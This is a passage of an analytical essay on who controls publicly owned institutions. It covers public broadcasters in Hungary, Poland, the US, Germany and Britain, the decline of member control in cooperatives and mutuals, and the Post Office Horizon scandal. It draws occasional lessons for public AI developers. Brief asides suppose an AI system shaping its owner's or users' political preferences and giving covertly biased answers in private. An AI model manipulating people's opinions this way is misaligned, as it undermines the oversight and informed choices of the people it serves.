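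Hanretty also studied who sat on broadcasters' boards in six countries. He expected boards to be less partisan when more parties had to agree on the members, but found the least partisan members where the government appointed them at its own discretion. When parliament chooses a board, it is easier for each party to appoint its own people than for all the parties to agree on neutral ones. But governments in countries like Britain may have avoided partisan appointments for other reasons, so the same rule could produce a very different result in a country with weaker habits of restraint.

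Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a chief executive may last by obeying every government. Hanretty thinks this is rare, since only 12 of the 266 stayed more than 12 years. The score also doesn't capture financial pressure unless it forces a chief executive out. *Monitoring political independence of public service media* (Simunjak, 2016) addresses this for 19 EU countries by examining the rules on both funding and management, and how far governments follow them.

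Histories of single broadcasters show how governments use their powers, but not how often, because takeovers produce laws, lawsuits and news reports, while researchers have little to write about when ministers leave a broadcaster alone for 30 years. In Hanretty's sample of 36 broadcasters, 14 scored at least 0.85 for independence and only four below 0.5.

### Hungary: the same majority rule, used twice

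Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. Within months it created a media authority, and the prime minister appointed its head for nine years. The head also chaired a new Media Council, and parliament filled the council's other four seats with Fidesz nominees, also for nine years.

In 2011 a central fund, MTVA, took over the public broadcasters' assets and most of their staff, so the companies legally responsible for the programmes no longer employed most of the people who made them. The council's chair chose the head of MTVA. About 1,000 employees lost their jobs that year. In 2015 parliament merged the television, radio and news agency companies into one, which still depended on MTVA.

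Fidesz lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won enough seats to change the constitution. According to Topky.sk's *Strana Tisza chce vrátiť verejnoprávne médiá maďarskej verejnosti*, Tisza's bill ended the terms of the existing media chiefs and put the culture minister in charge until their successors arrived. Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria* describes the law parliament passed in June. A board of nine exercises the state's ownership rights, with three members nominated by the governing party, three by the opposition and three by media organisations. The board chooses directors-general through open competitions, and from 2028 parliament will set budgets for three years at a time.

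In November the board held public hearings and elected Attila Kert, who had led Euronews's Hungarian newsroom, to run the new broadcaster. The vote was six to one, according to Teraz.sk's *Novým šéfom verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku je Attila Kert* (2026).

These rules leave the government much less control than Fidesz had, but the opposition's right to nominate doesn't guarantee its nominees seats. In September parliament elected members to the Media Council, which is separate from the broadcaster's board. It rejected the nominees of Fidesz and its ally KDNP, although a parliamentary committee had backed them, according to 24hod.sk's *Maďarský parlament zvolil nové vedenie Mediálnej rady, kandidáti Fideszu a KDNP neuspeli* (2026). Two seats stayed empty. The leader of Mi Hazánk, another opposition party, called the rejection scandalous, even though parliament had elected his own party's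 candidate.

### Poland: what a sole shareholder can do

Poland's Law and Justice party did not have enough seats to change the constitution, so it used ordinary laws to change who made appointments at the public broadcasters. An act passed in December 2015 ended the terms of the boards of the television company TVP and Polish Radio, and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. In 2016 parliament gave that power to a new National Media Council, where the ruling party held three of the five seats. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament could not exclude the older, constitutionally protected broadcasting council from appointments, but the government kept the new system.

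Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 but could not pass a new media law without the signature of President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice. So on 19 December the culture minister used the state's rights as sole shareholder to dismiss the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the state news agency under ordinary company law. Duda vetoed money for public media four days later, and the minister responded by putting the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them.

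The government's supporters argued that the National Media Council was based on an arrangement the tribunal had already found unconstitutional. The tribunal ruled against the liquidation in January 2024, but the government disputed the tribunal's legitimacy. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticised Law and Justice's control of public media, also doubted that the takeover was legal. Whether or not it was, the episode suggests that a statute may not protect a publicly owned AI company from ministers if one of them holds all of its shares.

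The companies were still in liquidation in 2026, according to Press.pl's *Nowa ustawa medialna pod koniec lipca na biurku prezydenta Karola Nawrockiego*. A bill would have ended the liquidation, but Tusk stopped it in July. RMF24's *Ustawa medialna podzielona. Cienkowska ma gotowe przepisy, czeka na zielone światło Tuska* relays a report that he feared losing control over what public media tell people. People close to him told RMF24 that President Karol Nawrocki, Duda's successor, would veto any useful change. That is believable, since Nawrocki has vetoed 48 government bills, according to The Straits Times' *Polish President Nawrocki vetoes digital content bill for second time*. Both explanations may be true, but the government can still send the bill to parliament even if it expects a veto.

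In 2026, TVP received almost 2 billion zlotys from the state's budget reserve in five instalments. The finance minister decided on each instalment after consulting a parliamentary committee.

These payments are hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025. It requires EU states to give public broadcasters adequate and predictable funding, to appoint their heads through open procedures, and to dismiss them early only in exceptional cases. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2025) stresses that these obligations are binding.

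The article's main effect in Poland so far has been to give the culture ministry an argument for guaranteed funding of about 2.5 billion zlotys a year, which the finance ministry says the budget cannot afford. Hungary's three-year budgets and open competitions fit the article better. But Hungary's law also ended every chief's term at once, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on early dismissal, although keeping Fidesz's appointees would have preserved the results of the earlier takeover.

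### The United States: taking the money away

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to local stations while keeping politicians from influencing programmes. The president nominates its board members and the Senate confirms them, but the law forbids federal officials to direct the corporation. Congress normally approved CPB's money two years in advance, which made it harder to punish stations for a particular broadcast.

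In April 2025, President Trump told three of the five directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) that he had dismissed them. The CPB sued, arguing that it was a private corporation and he had no power to dismiss them. On 1 May he ordered it to stop funding the networks NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. In July, Congress voted by 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House to cancel $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the CPB for the next two fiscal years. The CPB began closing in August, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

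Hanretty had given the CPB a score of 0.75, the same as Poland's TVP. A long record of stable leadership evidently did not protect the CPB from a majority willing to remove its funding.

Supporters of Congress's cut to public broadcasting argued that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund journalism, particularly journalism they consider biased. Congress also made the decision openly, and voters can hold its members responsible for it. Losing a grant is also different from being taken over, because stations that survive on donations no longer have to please Congress, though some rural stations had relied on federal money for much of their budgets. A public AI developer would find it harder to survive on donations, because few groups of small donors could pay for a large training run.

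### Broadcasters that kept their independence

Politicians have also tried to influence Germany's ZDF, which Hanretty scored at 0.91. In 2009 conservatives on its administrative board refused to extend the contract of its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Two German states challenged ZDF's rules in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state may hold at most a third of the seats on its supervisory bodies.

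The court has also limited the states' control over broadcasters' funding. An independent commission calculates how much German broadcasters need, and the states then approve the household fee. When Saxony-Anhalt alone blocked an increase in 2021, the court imposed it. The states failed to approve the next recommended increase, and the broadcasters sued again in 2024. Germany's arrangement depends on a court that governments obey, which Poland did not have.

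The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027. The government published its first proposals in December 2025 and received more than 110,000 responses, according to British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. O'Grady reported in *BBC licence fee could extend to streaming services under 'YouTube tax'* that detailed plans were due before Christmas 2026.

In October a committee of MPs recommended ending political appointments to the BBC's board and making its charter permanent. The committee said the ten-yearly charter review creates "an avoidable opportunity for political interference" (Cooper-Fiske, *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*). But the review is also the public's main chance to ask for changes to the BBC. Even with a permanent charter, ministers would keep strong influence over the BBC if they still set the licence fee.

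Households have some power because they can stop paying the licence fee if they give up live television and the BBC's video service. The BBC told the committee that 94% of households use its services and 80% pay the fee. Falling payments put pressure on managers, but they don't show whether people object to the news, the price or neither.

### Can people control what shapes their opinions?

Suppose 52% of voters oppose a government, and a broadcaster that the government controls persuades one in 20 of them to change sides. Opposition falls to 49.4%, and the government wins the election. It can then say that voters, who own the broadcaster, have approved of how it governs.

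An agent that can shape its owner's preferences is a deeper problem than a badly informed owner. Aghion and Tirole's model takes the principal's preferences as fixed, so their interests can align more closely only if the agent comes to want what the principal wants. If the agent could instead change her preferences to match its own, she would have no reason to use a veto, even if she were well informed about everything else. The concern applies to AI models because, in experiments, conversations with them have changed people's political opinions.

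Defenders of public broadcasting reply that independence exists to break this circle. In *Public Broadcasting and Political Interference*, Hanretty argues that independent broadcasters help democracy by giving voters information they can use to choose between parties. His earlier study explains that broadcasters can stay independent if managers adopt detailed rules on what journalists may broadcast, because politicians then have less reason to suspect bias. Journalists must accept the rules as their own, and rules that one government imposes work badly because the next may reject them.

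Even respected broadcasters have convinced only some of their public that they are independent. In polls that Hanretty collected, 42% of Britons in 2004 thought the BBC was independent of the government, and 38% of Danes said the same of Danmarks Radio in 2006. In a 1988 survey for Rai, 4.1% of Italians thought Rai was outside politics. The questions differed, so only the large gap between Italy and the other two countries is very meaningful.

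Viewers can also switch channels. The economists Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found that after Silvio Berlusconi returned to power in Italy in 2001, news on the main public channel moved to the right, and some left-leaning viewers switched to another public channel that the left still influenced. Polish voters removed Law and Justice in 2023 and Hungarian voters removed Fidesz in 2026, despite years of favorable coverage on public television. These defeats count against the strongest version of the argument, that a captured broadcaster makes whoever controls it unbeatable. But both countries still had independent media, and nobody knows whether fairer coverage would have brought the defeats sooner.

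The public would find bias harder to notice in an AI model than in a television channel. Everyone can watch the same bulletin, and an opposition party can time how long each politician speaks, but a model may give each person a different answer in private. However, a model is easier to audit in one way, because auditors can ask it the same thousand questions every week and compare the answers. They would need access to the version people use, including any hidden instructions its operator has added.

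### Who sets the aim of a recommender

Public broadcasters already use software to choose what people see and hear. BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio app, suggests programmes by predicting what a listener will play. The BBC first bought its recommender from an outside supplier, then built its own so that its staff had more control over it. The BBC published principles for machine learning in 2019, and editors set rules limiting what the system can suggest.

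The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined the BBC and other European public broadcasters in a 2022 report. It found that they struggled to turn public service values into measures, and relied heavily on figures for how much people clicked, watched or listened.

The choice of measure matters, for example, if a recommender scores each programme by combining the chance that a listener will play it with how much it would broaden what she hears.

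| Programme | Chance of playing | Breadth | Score with 20% weight on breadth | Score with 40% weight on breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Documentary on a ministry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The documentary ranks above the comedy when breadth has a weight above 30%. Whoever sets that weight has the same kind of power as the managers who chose the 95% threshold in the benefits case.

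Product and editorial managers make such choices at the BBC. Its charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, but doesn't rank the three. Ofcom can require the BBC to make certain kinds of programme easy to find online, but it doesn't set the recommender's formula, and licence payers have no vote on it.

The board could take over the decision by setting a minimum weight for breadth and publishing every change, which would give listeners a specific number to object to. But the government appoints some of the board, including its chair, so ministers' appointees would also gain a say in how often listeners hear about the documentary on the ministry.

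## Why member control weakens in cooperatives and mutuals

Unlike licence payers, who have no vote on how the BBC recommends programmes, members of a cooperative or mutual have votes, usually one each, and can in principle replace the whole board. Many scholars have still expected them to lose control. Their argument, which they call the degeneration thesis, is that a cooperative either fails commercially or survives by becoming like its private competitors.

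Sidney and Beatrice Webb, two British socialists, applied this argument to producer cooperatives, which are owned by their workers. In books and essays up to 1921, they argued that these firms lacked capital, customers and discipline, and that those that prospered tended to stop admitting members and hire ordinary employees. The Webbs preferred consumer-owned cooperatives.

The sociologist Robert Michels made a broader argument in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied the German Social Democrats because an unusually democratic party was a hard test for his theory. A large party needs full-time officials, who become skilled at running it and control its newspapers and money, while most members are glad to leave the work to them. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. The later sociologist Albert Meister described four stages: early enthusiasm and direct democracy, conventional management,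 a split between managers and members, and rule by the managers.

These accounts of why member control weakens combine several processes that call for different remedies. Employees without votes may replace members, members may stop taking part because one vote changes little, and managers may come to know far more than the board supervising them.

### Replacing members with employees

In *On the stability of the cooperative type of organization* (1984), the economist Avner Ben-Ner examined why a successful worker cooperative might stop admitting members. Suppose a cooperative of 100 members has £5 million a year left after paying for materials and equipment, so each member takes home £50,000. Other firms pay £30,000 for the same work. When a member retires, the others can admit a new member, who will also take £50,000, or hire an employee for £30,000 and share the difference. If *m* of the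 100 workers are members, each member receives

30,000 + 2,000,000/*m*

| Members | Employees | Income per member | Gain to each remaining member if an employee replaces the next one to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | £50,000 | £202 |
| 84 | 16 | £53,810 | £287 |
| 50 | 50 | £70,000 | £816 |
| 10 | 90 | £230,000 | £22,222 |

Replacing the first member gives each remaining member only £202 more a year, and many would give that up to keep the cooperative as it is. But the gain grows as the membership shrinks, and the workers with the most reason to object have no vote. Once only ten members are left, a majority of six can make decisions for all 100 people.

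Only a successful cooperative has this incentive to hire employees instead of admitting new members. If members earned less than the outside wage, an employee would cost more than a new member. The incentive would also disappear if employees worked less well because they get no share of the profit, and each brought in less than £30,000 instead of £50,000.

Members could instead sell their places when they leave. A place that pays £20,000 a year above the outside wage for 20 years is worth £400,000 before allowing for interest. If newcomers paid the full value, existing members would lose nothing by admitting them, but few workers could raise that much. Ben-Ner concluded that even a competitive market in memberships does not generally stop a cooperative from turning into a capitalist firm.

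Burdín (2013) reports in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* that markets for membership shares are rare. One reason is that a departing member may sell to the highest bidder, even if that person will be a poor colleague. In Uruguay, which he studied, workers hold individual shares in fewer than 10% of worker-managed firms.

The law can also limit hiring. Uruguayan producer cooperatives qualify for some tax advantages only if they have no more than one permanent employee for every five members. In the example, this limit would stop the process at 84 members, when each was earning less than £4,000 above the original income.

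Burdín used monthly social security records to follow 29,125 firms that started between 1997 and 2009, including 223 worker-managed ones. Of the worker-managed firms, 40.4% closed, compared with 53% of the conventional ones. This comparison slightly favors the worker-managed firms, because Uruguayan cooperatives must start with at least six members, while most conventional firms start smaller, and small firms fail more often. After excluding the smallest firms and allowing for the cooperatives' lower payroll taxes, he found that a worker-managed firm's risk of closing at any given time was 29% lower. By sector, the advantage was clear in services but not in manufacturing or transport.

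A cooperative might survive by degenerating, so Burdín also left out firms whose employees had averaged more than 20% of the number of members, and the result held. However, his 223 firms were only 74% of those registered as producer cooperatives, because the rest exceeded the 20% ratio when they started. Those firms had many workers without votes from the beginning, so they can't have degenerated gradually.

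In *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms*, Saul Estrin and Derek Jones tested the same prediction on French producer cooperatives of the 1970s and did not find the general decline it implies. In *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, Olsen (2013) compared survival rates from several studies and argued that they contradict some of the usual explanations for why worker cooperatives are rare. The Webbs therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about whether these firms could last. But survival rates don't measure whether members still control the managers of the firms that survive.

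### Mondragon's workers without votes

Mondragon is a federation of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country that dates from 1956. From the 1990s, its cooperatives expanded by buying or founding ordinary companies elsewhere in Spain and abroad, generally without making the workers there members. By the early 2010s, fewer than half of the group's roughly 80,000 workers were members.

Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made household appliances, was Mondragon's oldest industrial cooperative. It bought the Polish company Wrozamet in 1999 and the French company Brandt in 2005, partly with borrowed money. Sales collapsed after Spain's housing crash. In late 2013 the rest of Mondragon refused to put in more money, and Fagor failed with debts of more than €800 million.

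Mondragon found other jobs or early retirement for most of the Basque members, though many lost savings they had invested in the firm. Workers in Poland and France had no comparable protection, and they never had a vote on the expansion that put their jobs at risk.

Members had votes but still struggled to supervise managers. Imanol Basterretxea, Chris Cornforth and Iñaki Heras-Saizarbitoria studied the collapse and blamed it partly on governance, because the workers whom members elected to the governing council often lacked the business knowledge to question management's plans.

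In 2009 members of Eroski, Mondragon's supermarket chain, agreed to open membership, and with it the vote, to tens of thousands of employees in subsidiaries, but losses after the financial crisis stopped most of the plan. Ben-Ner's model suggests that such expansions are hard to time, because members have most reason to keep newcomers out when the firm is doing well and newcomers have least reason to buy a place when it is doing badly.

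### When one vote changes little

The Co-operative Group is Britain's largest consumer cooperative. After the bank it then owned nearly collapsed in 2013, it asked Paul Myners, a former government minister and company chairman, to review its governance. His *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014) gives the turnout in the Group's committee elections. The table adds two votes in 2026 by members of Southern Co-op, a smaller retailer, on whether to merge with the Group. The figures for those votes come from Convenience Store and Co-op News' *Southern Co-op members back resolution to merge with Co-op Group*.

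| Vote | Members | Votes cast | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative Group committees, 2011 | 7.2 million | 350,000 | 4.9% |
| Co-operative Group committees, 2012 | 7.6 million | 220,000 | 2.9% |
| Co-operative Group committees, 2013 | 7.9 million | 240,000 | 3.0% |
| Southern Co-op merger, first vote | 300,000 | 13,361 | 4.5% |
| Southern Co-op merger, second vote | 300,000 | 16,091 | 5.4% |

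Turnout figures depend heavily on who counts as a possible voter. In 2012 the Group sent ballot papers to 1.6 million members, down from 3.5 million the year before. Turnout among recipients rose from 10% to 14%, although 130,000 fewer people voted.

Most members have little to gain from voting. Suppose 240,000 members vote in a single national election for the board, and each is equally likely to support either side. One extra vote would decide the result about once in 600 elections. If the better board is worth £20 to each member, a member gains about 3p on average by voting for it. If one side can expect 51% of the vote, her chance of deciding the result is practically zero. In a worker cooperative with 21 members, her vote would decide an evenly balanced question 18% of the time, and the question might be worth £1,000 to her.

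A small organised group can win more easily when most members don't vote. The result may also be unrepresentative, because members decide for themselves whether to vote. Low turnout alone wouldn't cause this, since an opinion poll of 240,000 randomly chosen members would be extremely accurate.

Turnout at Southern Co-op was low even though its leaders had warned that the alternative to a merger was liquidation. About 97% of those who took part in the first vote supported the merger. The board had already turned down an approach from another cooperative, OurCoop, so members had to choose between accepting the deal the board had negotiated and risking the loss of the business. The directors said they needed £40–50 million by the end of June and could not find it elsewhere. This may have been true, but members had no practical way to check.

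Members vote in large numbers when they have enough to gain. Britain's building societies are mutual lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, and these members gained most by voting to give up their ownership. A 1986 law let societies convert into companies with shareholders. Abbey National converted in 1989, and most of the other large societies converted or sold themselves to banks between 1995 and 2000. When Halifax converted in 1997, more than seven million members received free shares, typically worth well over £1,000.

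If a society with eight million members converts and shares out reserves of £8 billion, each member gets £1,000. Earlier generations of members built up much of that money, and future members would have benefited from it, but only current members can vote on the conversion. Some people opened accounts at several societies just to qualify for the next payment.

Conversion differs from degeneration in the strict sense because members choose to change the legal form and sell their control. By early 2009 none of the converted societies was still an independent bank, though the financial crisis also destroyed banks that had never been mutual.

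Nationwide, the largest society to stay mutual, narrowly defeated a proposal to convert in 1998. It already required new members to give any conversion payment to charity, which removed the reason for joining just to force a conversion without taking away anyone's vote.

A firm can remain mutual while its members decide little. Nationwide's members elect its directors and vote on "key resolutions" (Nationwide, *Our Annual General Meeting*, 2026). But in 2024 Nationwide bought the bank Virgin Money for about £2.9 billion without a member vote, because the law did not require one.

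### The Co-operative Group before and after 2014

The Co-operative Group protected itself from conversion in a way that weakened members' votes. After the businessman Andrew Regan tried to break it up in the 1990s, the Group adopted a deliberately complicated electoral system. Ordinary members elected only area committees. The committees' members then elected the regional boards, and chose 15 of the Group's directors from among the regional board members. A new member needed at least five years to reach the top board, and only about 35 people were eligible for those 15 seats. Fewer than one member in 10,000 could vote on changing the system.

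The system did not produce directors who could supervise a large business, and Myners called the result a "façade of control". The Group's bank was £1.5 billion short of capital, and the Group lost £2.5 billion in 2013. Myners found that several of the 15 directors did not understand the financial terms in their board papers. Some admitted relying on the accountants among them, none of whom had experience of an organisation that size. Others complained that they couldn't control the executives, and one person told him that the board was "for rubber-stamping".

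Elster (1989) answered the objection that workers lack expertise by pointing out that cooperatives can hire experts, and that choosing a good expert takes far less knowledge than being one. But the Group's elections did not test even candidates' ability to choose experts. Sitting directors also had a strong reason to keep their seats, because they earned between £18,000 and £44,000 a year from their various posts in the Group and several had given up other jobs.

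Myners proposed a smaller board of executives and independent directors with experience of large companies. A council of elected members would hold the board to account, and all members would get an equal vote. Myners had resigned from the board after a dispute during his review, so he was not a neutral observer by the end. Professional directors also do not guarantee that a company will succeed, since Royal Bank of Scotland had plenty of them when it failed in 2008. In the University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*, John Thanassoulis of Warwick Business School argued that without members on the board, the independent directors would be "almost unassailable".

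Co-op Group adopted most of the plan in August 2014 but kept a few board seats for directors nominated by members. Co-op Group's *Motions* (2026) shows that members' votes on directors are now binding, while their votes on the annual report and executives' pay are advisory. The board's nominations committee selects the independent candidates, so members can reject a candidate but have little chance to choose between rivals. In 2026, after the Group lost £126 million in a year, just over 90% of voters approved the pay report. They may have accepted that a severe cyberattack caused much of the loss, or may not have read the report.

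Members can also propose motions, which are advisory too. In May 2025, 72.8% of voters supported one about trade with Israel (Co-op Group, 2025). The following month, the Group said it would stop buying goods from 17 countries, including Israel, on human rights grounds. It had been reviewing its suppliers before the vote, so the motion may not have caused the change, but the board acted in line with it.

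The member-nominated directors have also included someone who could run the company. Co-op News' *Shirine Khoury-Haq to leave UK’s Co-op Group amid £126m loss* reported in March 2026 that one of them, Kate Allum, would become interim chief executive. She had previously led a dairy cooperative, experience that few of the directors Myners criticised could have matched.

Even with better elections, managers would still know more than members. In 2026 OurCoop proposed bonuses of about £2.7 million for three executives in a year when its trading profit halved to £4.3 million, according to Co-op News' *OurCoop trading profit halves to £4.3m in hard year*. Other senior managers had heard that they would get no bonus because the company had missed its profit target. OurCoop said it had faced a real risk of losing senior executives. Members would find it hard to judge whether those executives would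 have left, and the executives themselves, who knew best, stood to receive the bonuses.

### What has kept members in control

Chris Cornforth's *Patterns of Cooperative Management* (1995) describes four long-lived British worker cooperatives that had grown and appointed specialised managers. He found that the loss of democratic control was not inevitable and showed how members could restore it after it had weakened. According to a summary by GEO, an American cooperative publication, Cornforth worried more about unofficial leaders than official managers, because members cannot easily hold someone to account for unacknowledged power. He advised cooperatives to review their democracy as regularly as their finances.

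Later researchers have found similar renewal elsewhere. Langmead (2017) studied three small British worker cooperatives and challenged the degeneration thesis. *Worker cooperative ‘regeneration’* (Garcia and McLachlan, 2025) describes a case from Brazil's landless workers' movement. A few cases are enough to refute the claim that degeneration is inevitable, but researchers tend to study cooperatives that have lasted, so the cases can't show how often members regain control.

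The classic exception to Michels's iron law of oligarchy is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers and had two permanent parties that regularly replaced each other in office. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman examined why. Many printers worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not run, so the opposition could recruit and spread its views without the leaders' help. Union officers also earned little more than skilled printers, so an officer who lost an election could go back to printing without much hardship.

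Before 2014, conditions at the Co-operative Group were almost the opposite of those in the printers' union. Its members barely knew one another, the Group controlled the main means of reaching them, and directors who lost their seats could lose much of their income. Lipset and his colleagues thought the printers' conditions were rare, so they regarded the union as an exception that mostly supported Michels.

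Member control also depends on members wanting similar things. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that voting becomes slow and expensive when owners' interests differ, and found that member ownership does best where those interests are alike. Partners in a law firm do similar work, and farmers in a dairy cooperative all want a good price for milk. One of the Group's directors told Myners that some colleagues wanted dividends or low prices, while others wanted to do social good or sell "free range chickens". When owners are divided like this, managers can find some support for almost any plan.

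Kremer (1997), in *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?*, models how differences in members' ability can harm a cooperative. Suppose three members bring in £20,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The average is £50,000, so the first two gain from equal sharing and can outvote the third. The third then has less reason to work hard or to stay. If they instead brought in £30,000, £55,000 and £65,000, the average would be the same, but two of them would lose from equal sharing and would vote against it.

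Hansmann's argument is compatible with *Union Democracy*, where organised disagreement protected members, because the printers shared a trade and wanted much the same from their employers. They disagreed about who should lead the union and how hard it should bargain, which an election can settle. A cooperative probably needs members with similar interests and at least two groups capable of running it.

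Hansmann also points out that customers may benefit from owning a firm they barely control. A mutual insurer has no outside investors to profit from high prices, so its managers have less reason to overcharge. Members may therefore get a fair deal even when few of them vote, though low turnout means they would probably be slow to notice a bad one.

### What AI advice could change

The effects described here are inferred from how cooperatives already work, not measured in cooperatives that use AI. Elected directors like those Myners met probably have the most to gain from AI. An AI system could explain a capital shortfall in plain words, compare the bank's forecasts with its past results and suggest questions for the finance director. This would make it easier for directors to meet Elster's standard of being able to judge experts without being experts themselves.

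Ordinary members would gain less. If the accounts take three hours to read and a member values her time at £10 an hour, reading them costs her £30. An AI system that cut this to three minutes would reduce the cost to 50p, still far more than the 3p her vote was worth in the earlier example. A member of a 100-seat council would have much more reason to prepare, because she would decide about 8% of evenly balanced votes. Cheaper information may therefore strengthen representatives more than it raises turnout.

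Members could also let an AI assistant vote for them. If each member told it what they cared about, such as prices or animal welfare, its votes might represent all eight million members better than the votes of the 3% who took part in 2013. But if a million members used the same assistant and kept its default settings, the company that made it could outvote all the members who had read the papers. The Group's old regional boards also cast their members' votes as a block, but members knew who was casting them.

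Managers would have the same AI tools as members, but better data. They could ask about every store's sales, while members could ask only about what the company had published. Directors can see more than members, but they usually can't give confidential board papers to an outside service. They would probably use a system that management had bought and set up, which might not point out documents that management had left out. Members could reduce this problem by giving their council a legal right to the underlying records and letting it choose its own system.

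AI could also change the incentive in Ben-Ner's model. If software could do a retiring member's job for £5,000 a year, using it would raise each remaining member's income by £455, compared with £202 from hiring an employee. If software replaced retiring members until 50 were left, each would earn £95,000. Uruguay's 20% limit would not prevent this, because it applies only to employees. Everyone still working at the cooperative could be a member with an equal vote, but there would be half as many members.

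## Public bodies that relied on automated systems

The British state owns all of the Post Office, which for more than a decade used data from faulty accounting software to prosecute the people who ran its branches. The government could appoint and dismiss directors, and from 2012 it had an official on the board. The case shows in unusual detail what a public owner learns and does when its company trusts a system the owner cannot check.

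The system, Horizon, added up transactions by rules that programmers had written, and was not AI. Computer Weekly describes it as Britain's largest non-military IT project at the time, and reports that negotiators ignored warning signs before the government bought it.

### How a shortfall became proof of theft

Self-employed postmasters run most Post Office branches. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied from 1999, calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and the postmaster counted what was there. If a software error recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, Horizon would add £2,000 to the expected cash, and the branch would appear £1,000 short.

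The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. Postmasters began complaining almost immediately after the launch. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" and demanded that they repay the losses under their contracts.

A postmaster had to accept Horizon's figure before starting the next accounting period. Some signed accounts they knew were wrong, hoping the money would turn up, which exposed them to a second charge, false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office itself investigated and prosecuted the postmasters from whom it was claiming money.

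As the Post Office was rolling out Horizon, Parliament abolished the prosecution's duty to prove that a computer was working. Courts then presumed that it was unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The evidence a postmaster needed was in Fujitsu's records, and the Post Office's main technical witness, Gareth Jenkins, was a Fujitsu engineer. In 2010, after he testified, a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

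Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives figures of more than 700 convictions and around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The lower figure probably covers only cases the Post Office itself brought. Other authorities also prosecuted postmasters. The Department for Work and Pensions took about 100 to court over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reported that Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them.

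### What the board and the government heard

Some Post Office directors apparently did not know that the company ran its own prosecutions. According to a hearing transcript from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the company admitted that key information about Horizon was not passed up or across the organisation.

The board did receive warnings. In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. Their interim report of July 2013 said they had so far found no system-wide fault, but it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. Post Office Scandal's *Closing statements* quotes a submission to the inquiry describing the board's failure to challenge executives over this report as significant. Also in July 2013, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The BBC's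 *The Post Office inquiry concludes, with applause in the room* calls this advice the beginning of the end of the company's role as a prosecutor. But the Post Office did not disclose the advice to people who had already been convicted until 2020.

The government's official on the board came from the Shareholder Executive, which later became UK Government Investments. In its closing submissions, UK Government Investments (2024) admits that it was "too trusting" of executives, Fujitsu and outside reviews, and too ready to dismiss postmasters' concerns. It blames the original failure on executives who played down every risk. That account suits UK Government Investments, which represented the shareholder, but it is also an admission that a board seat gave the government little information beyond what the company chose to supply.

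Ministers were even further removed from the company's operations. In 2010 the minister responsible, Ed Davey, at first refused to meet Alan Bates, a former postmaster who led the campaign, citing the government's arm's-length relationship with the company. The Department for Business and Trade (2024), which holds the shares, still defends that relationship. It told the inquiry that about a hundred ministers share responsibility for 423 agencies and other public bodies, and rarely have the experience to run a business. It argued that they should therefore set strategy and leave operations to the board. However, it regrets that officials often treated this division as "inflexible dogma" and drafted ministers' letters accordingly.

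A single complaint about Horizon was an operational matter for managers, but hundreds suggested that the company was prosecuting people on bad evidence, which was a matter for its owner, the government. To tell the difference, a minister had to know whether the complaints had a common cause, and her officials put that question to the company.

The department also argues that it had no quick legal way to stop the board except by dismissing directors. Yet it says that ministers intervened whenever they thought it necessary. In 2015 one of them, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked the incoming chairman, Tim Parker, to look into Horizon. He commissioned a review by the barrister Jonathan Swift, who recommended further investigation. Although Neville-Rolfe had used her authority, she still depended on the company for the answer, and Parker did not give her the review. The company stopped the follow-up work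 when postmasters sued.

### What finally broke through

The correction came from outside the chain of ownership. Computer Weekly published seven postmasters' stories in 2009, and postmasters began to organise. Many of them had heard from the Post Office's helpline that nobody else had a problem. About 555 postmasters later brought a joint case, funded by an outside investor. The court could order Fujitsu to disclose its internal error records, which no minister had done.

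According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case. After losing the first main judgment in March 2019, it tried and failed to have the judge removed. That December, he ruled that Horizon had not been reliable. UK Government Investments says even the board began to understand the problem only after the March judgment.

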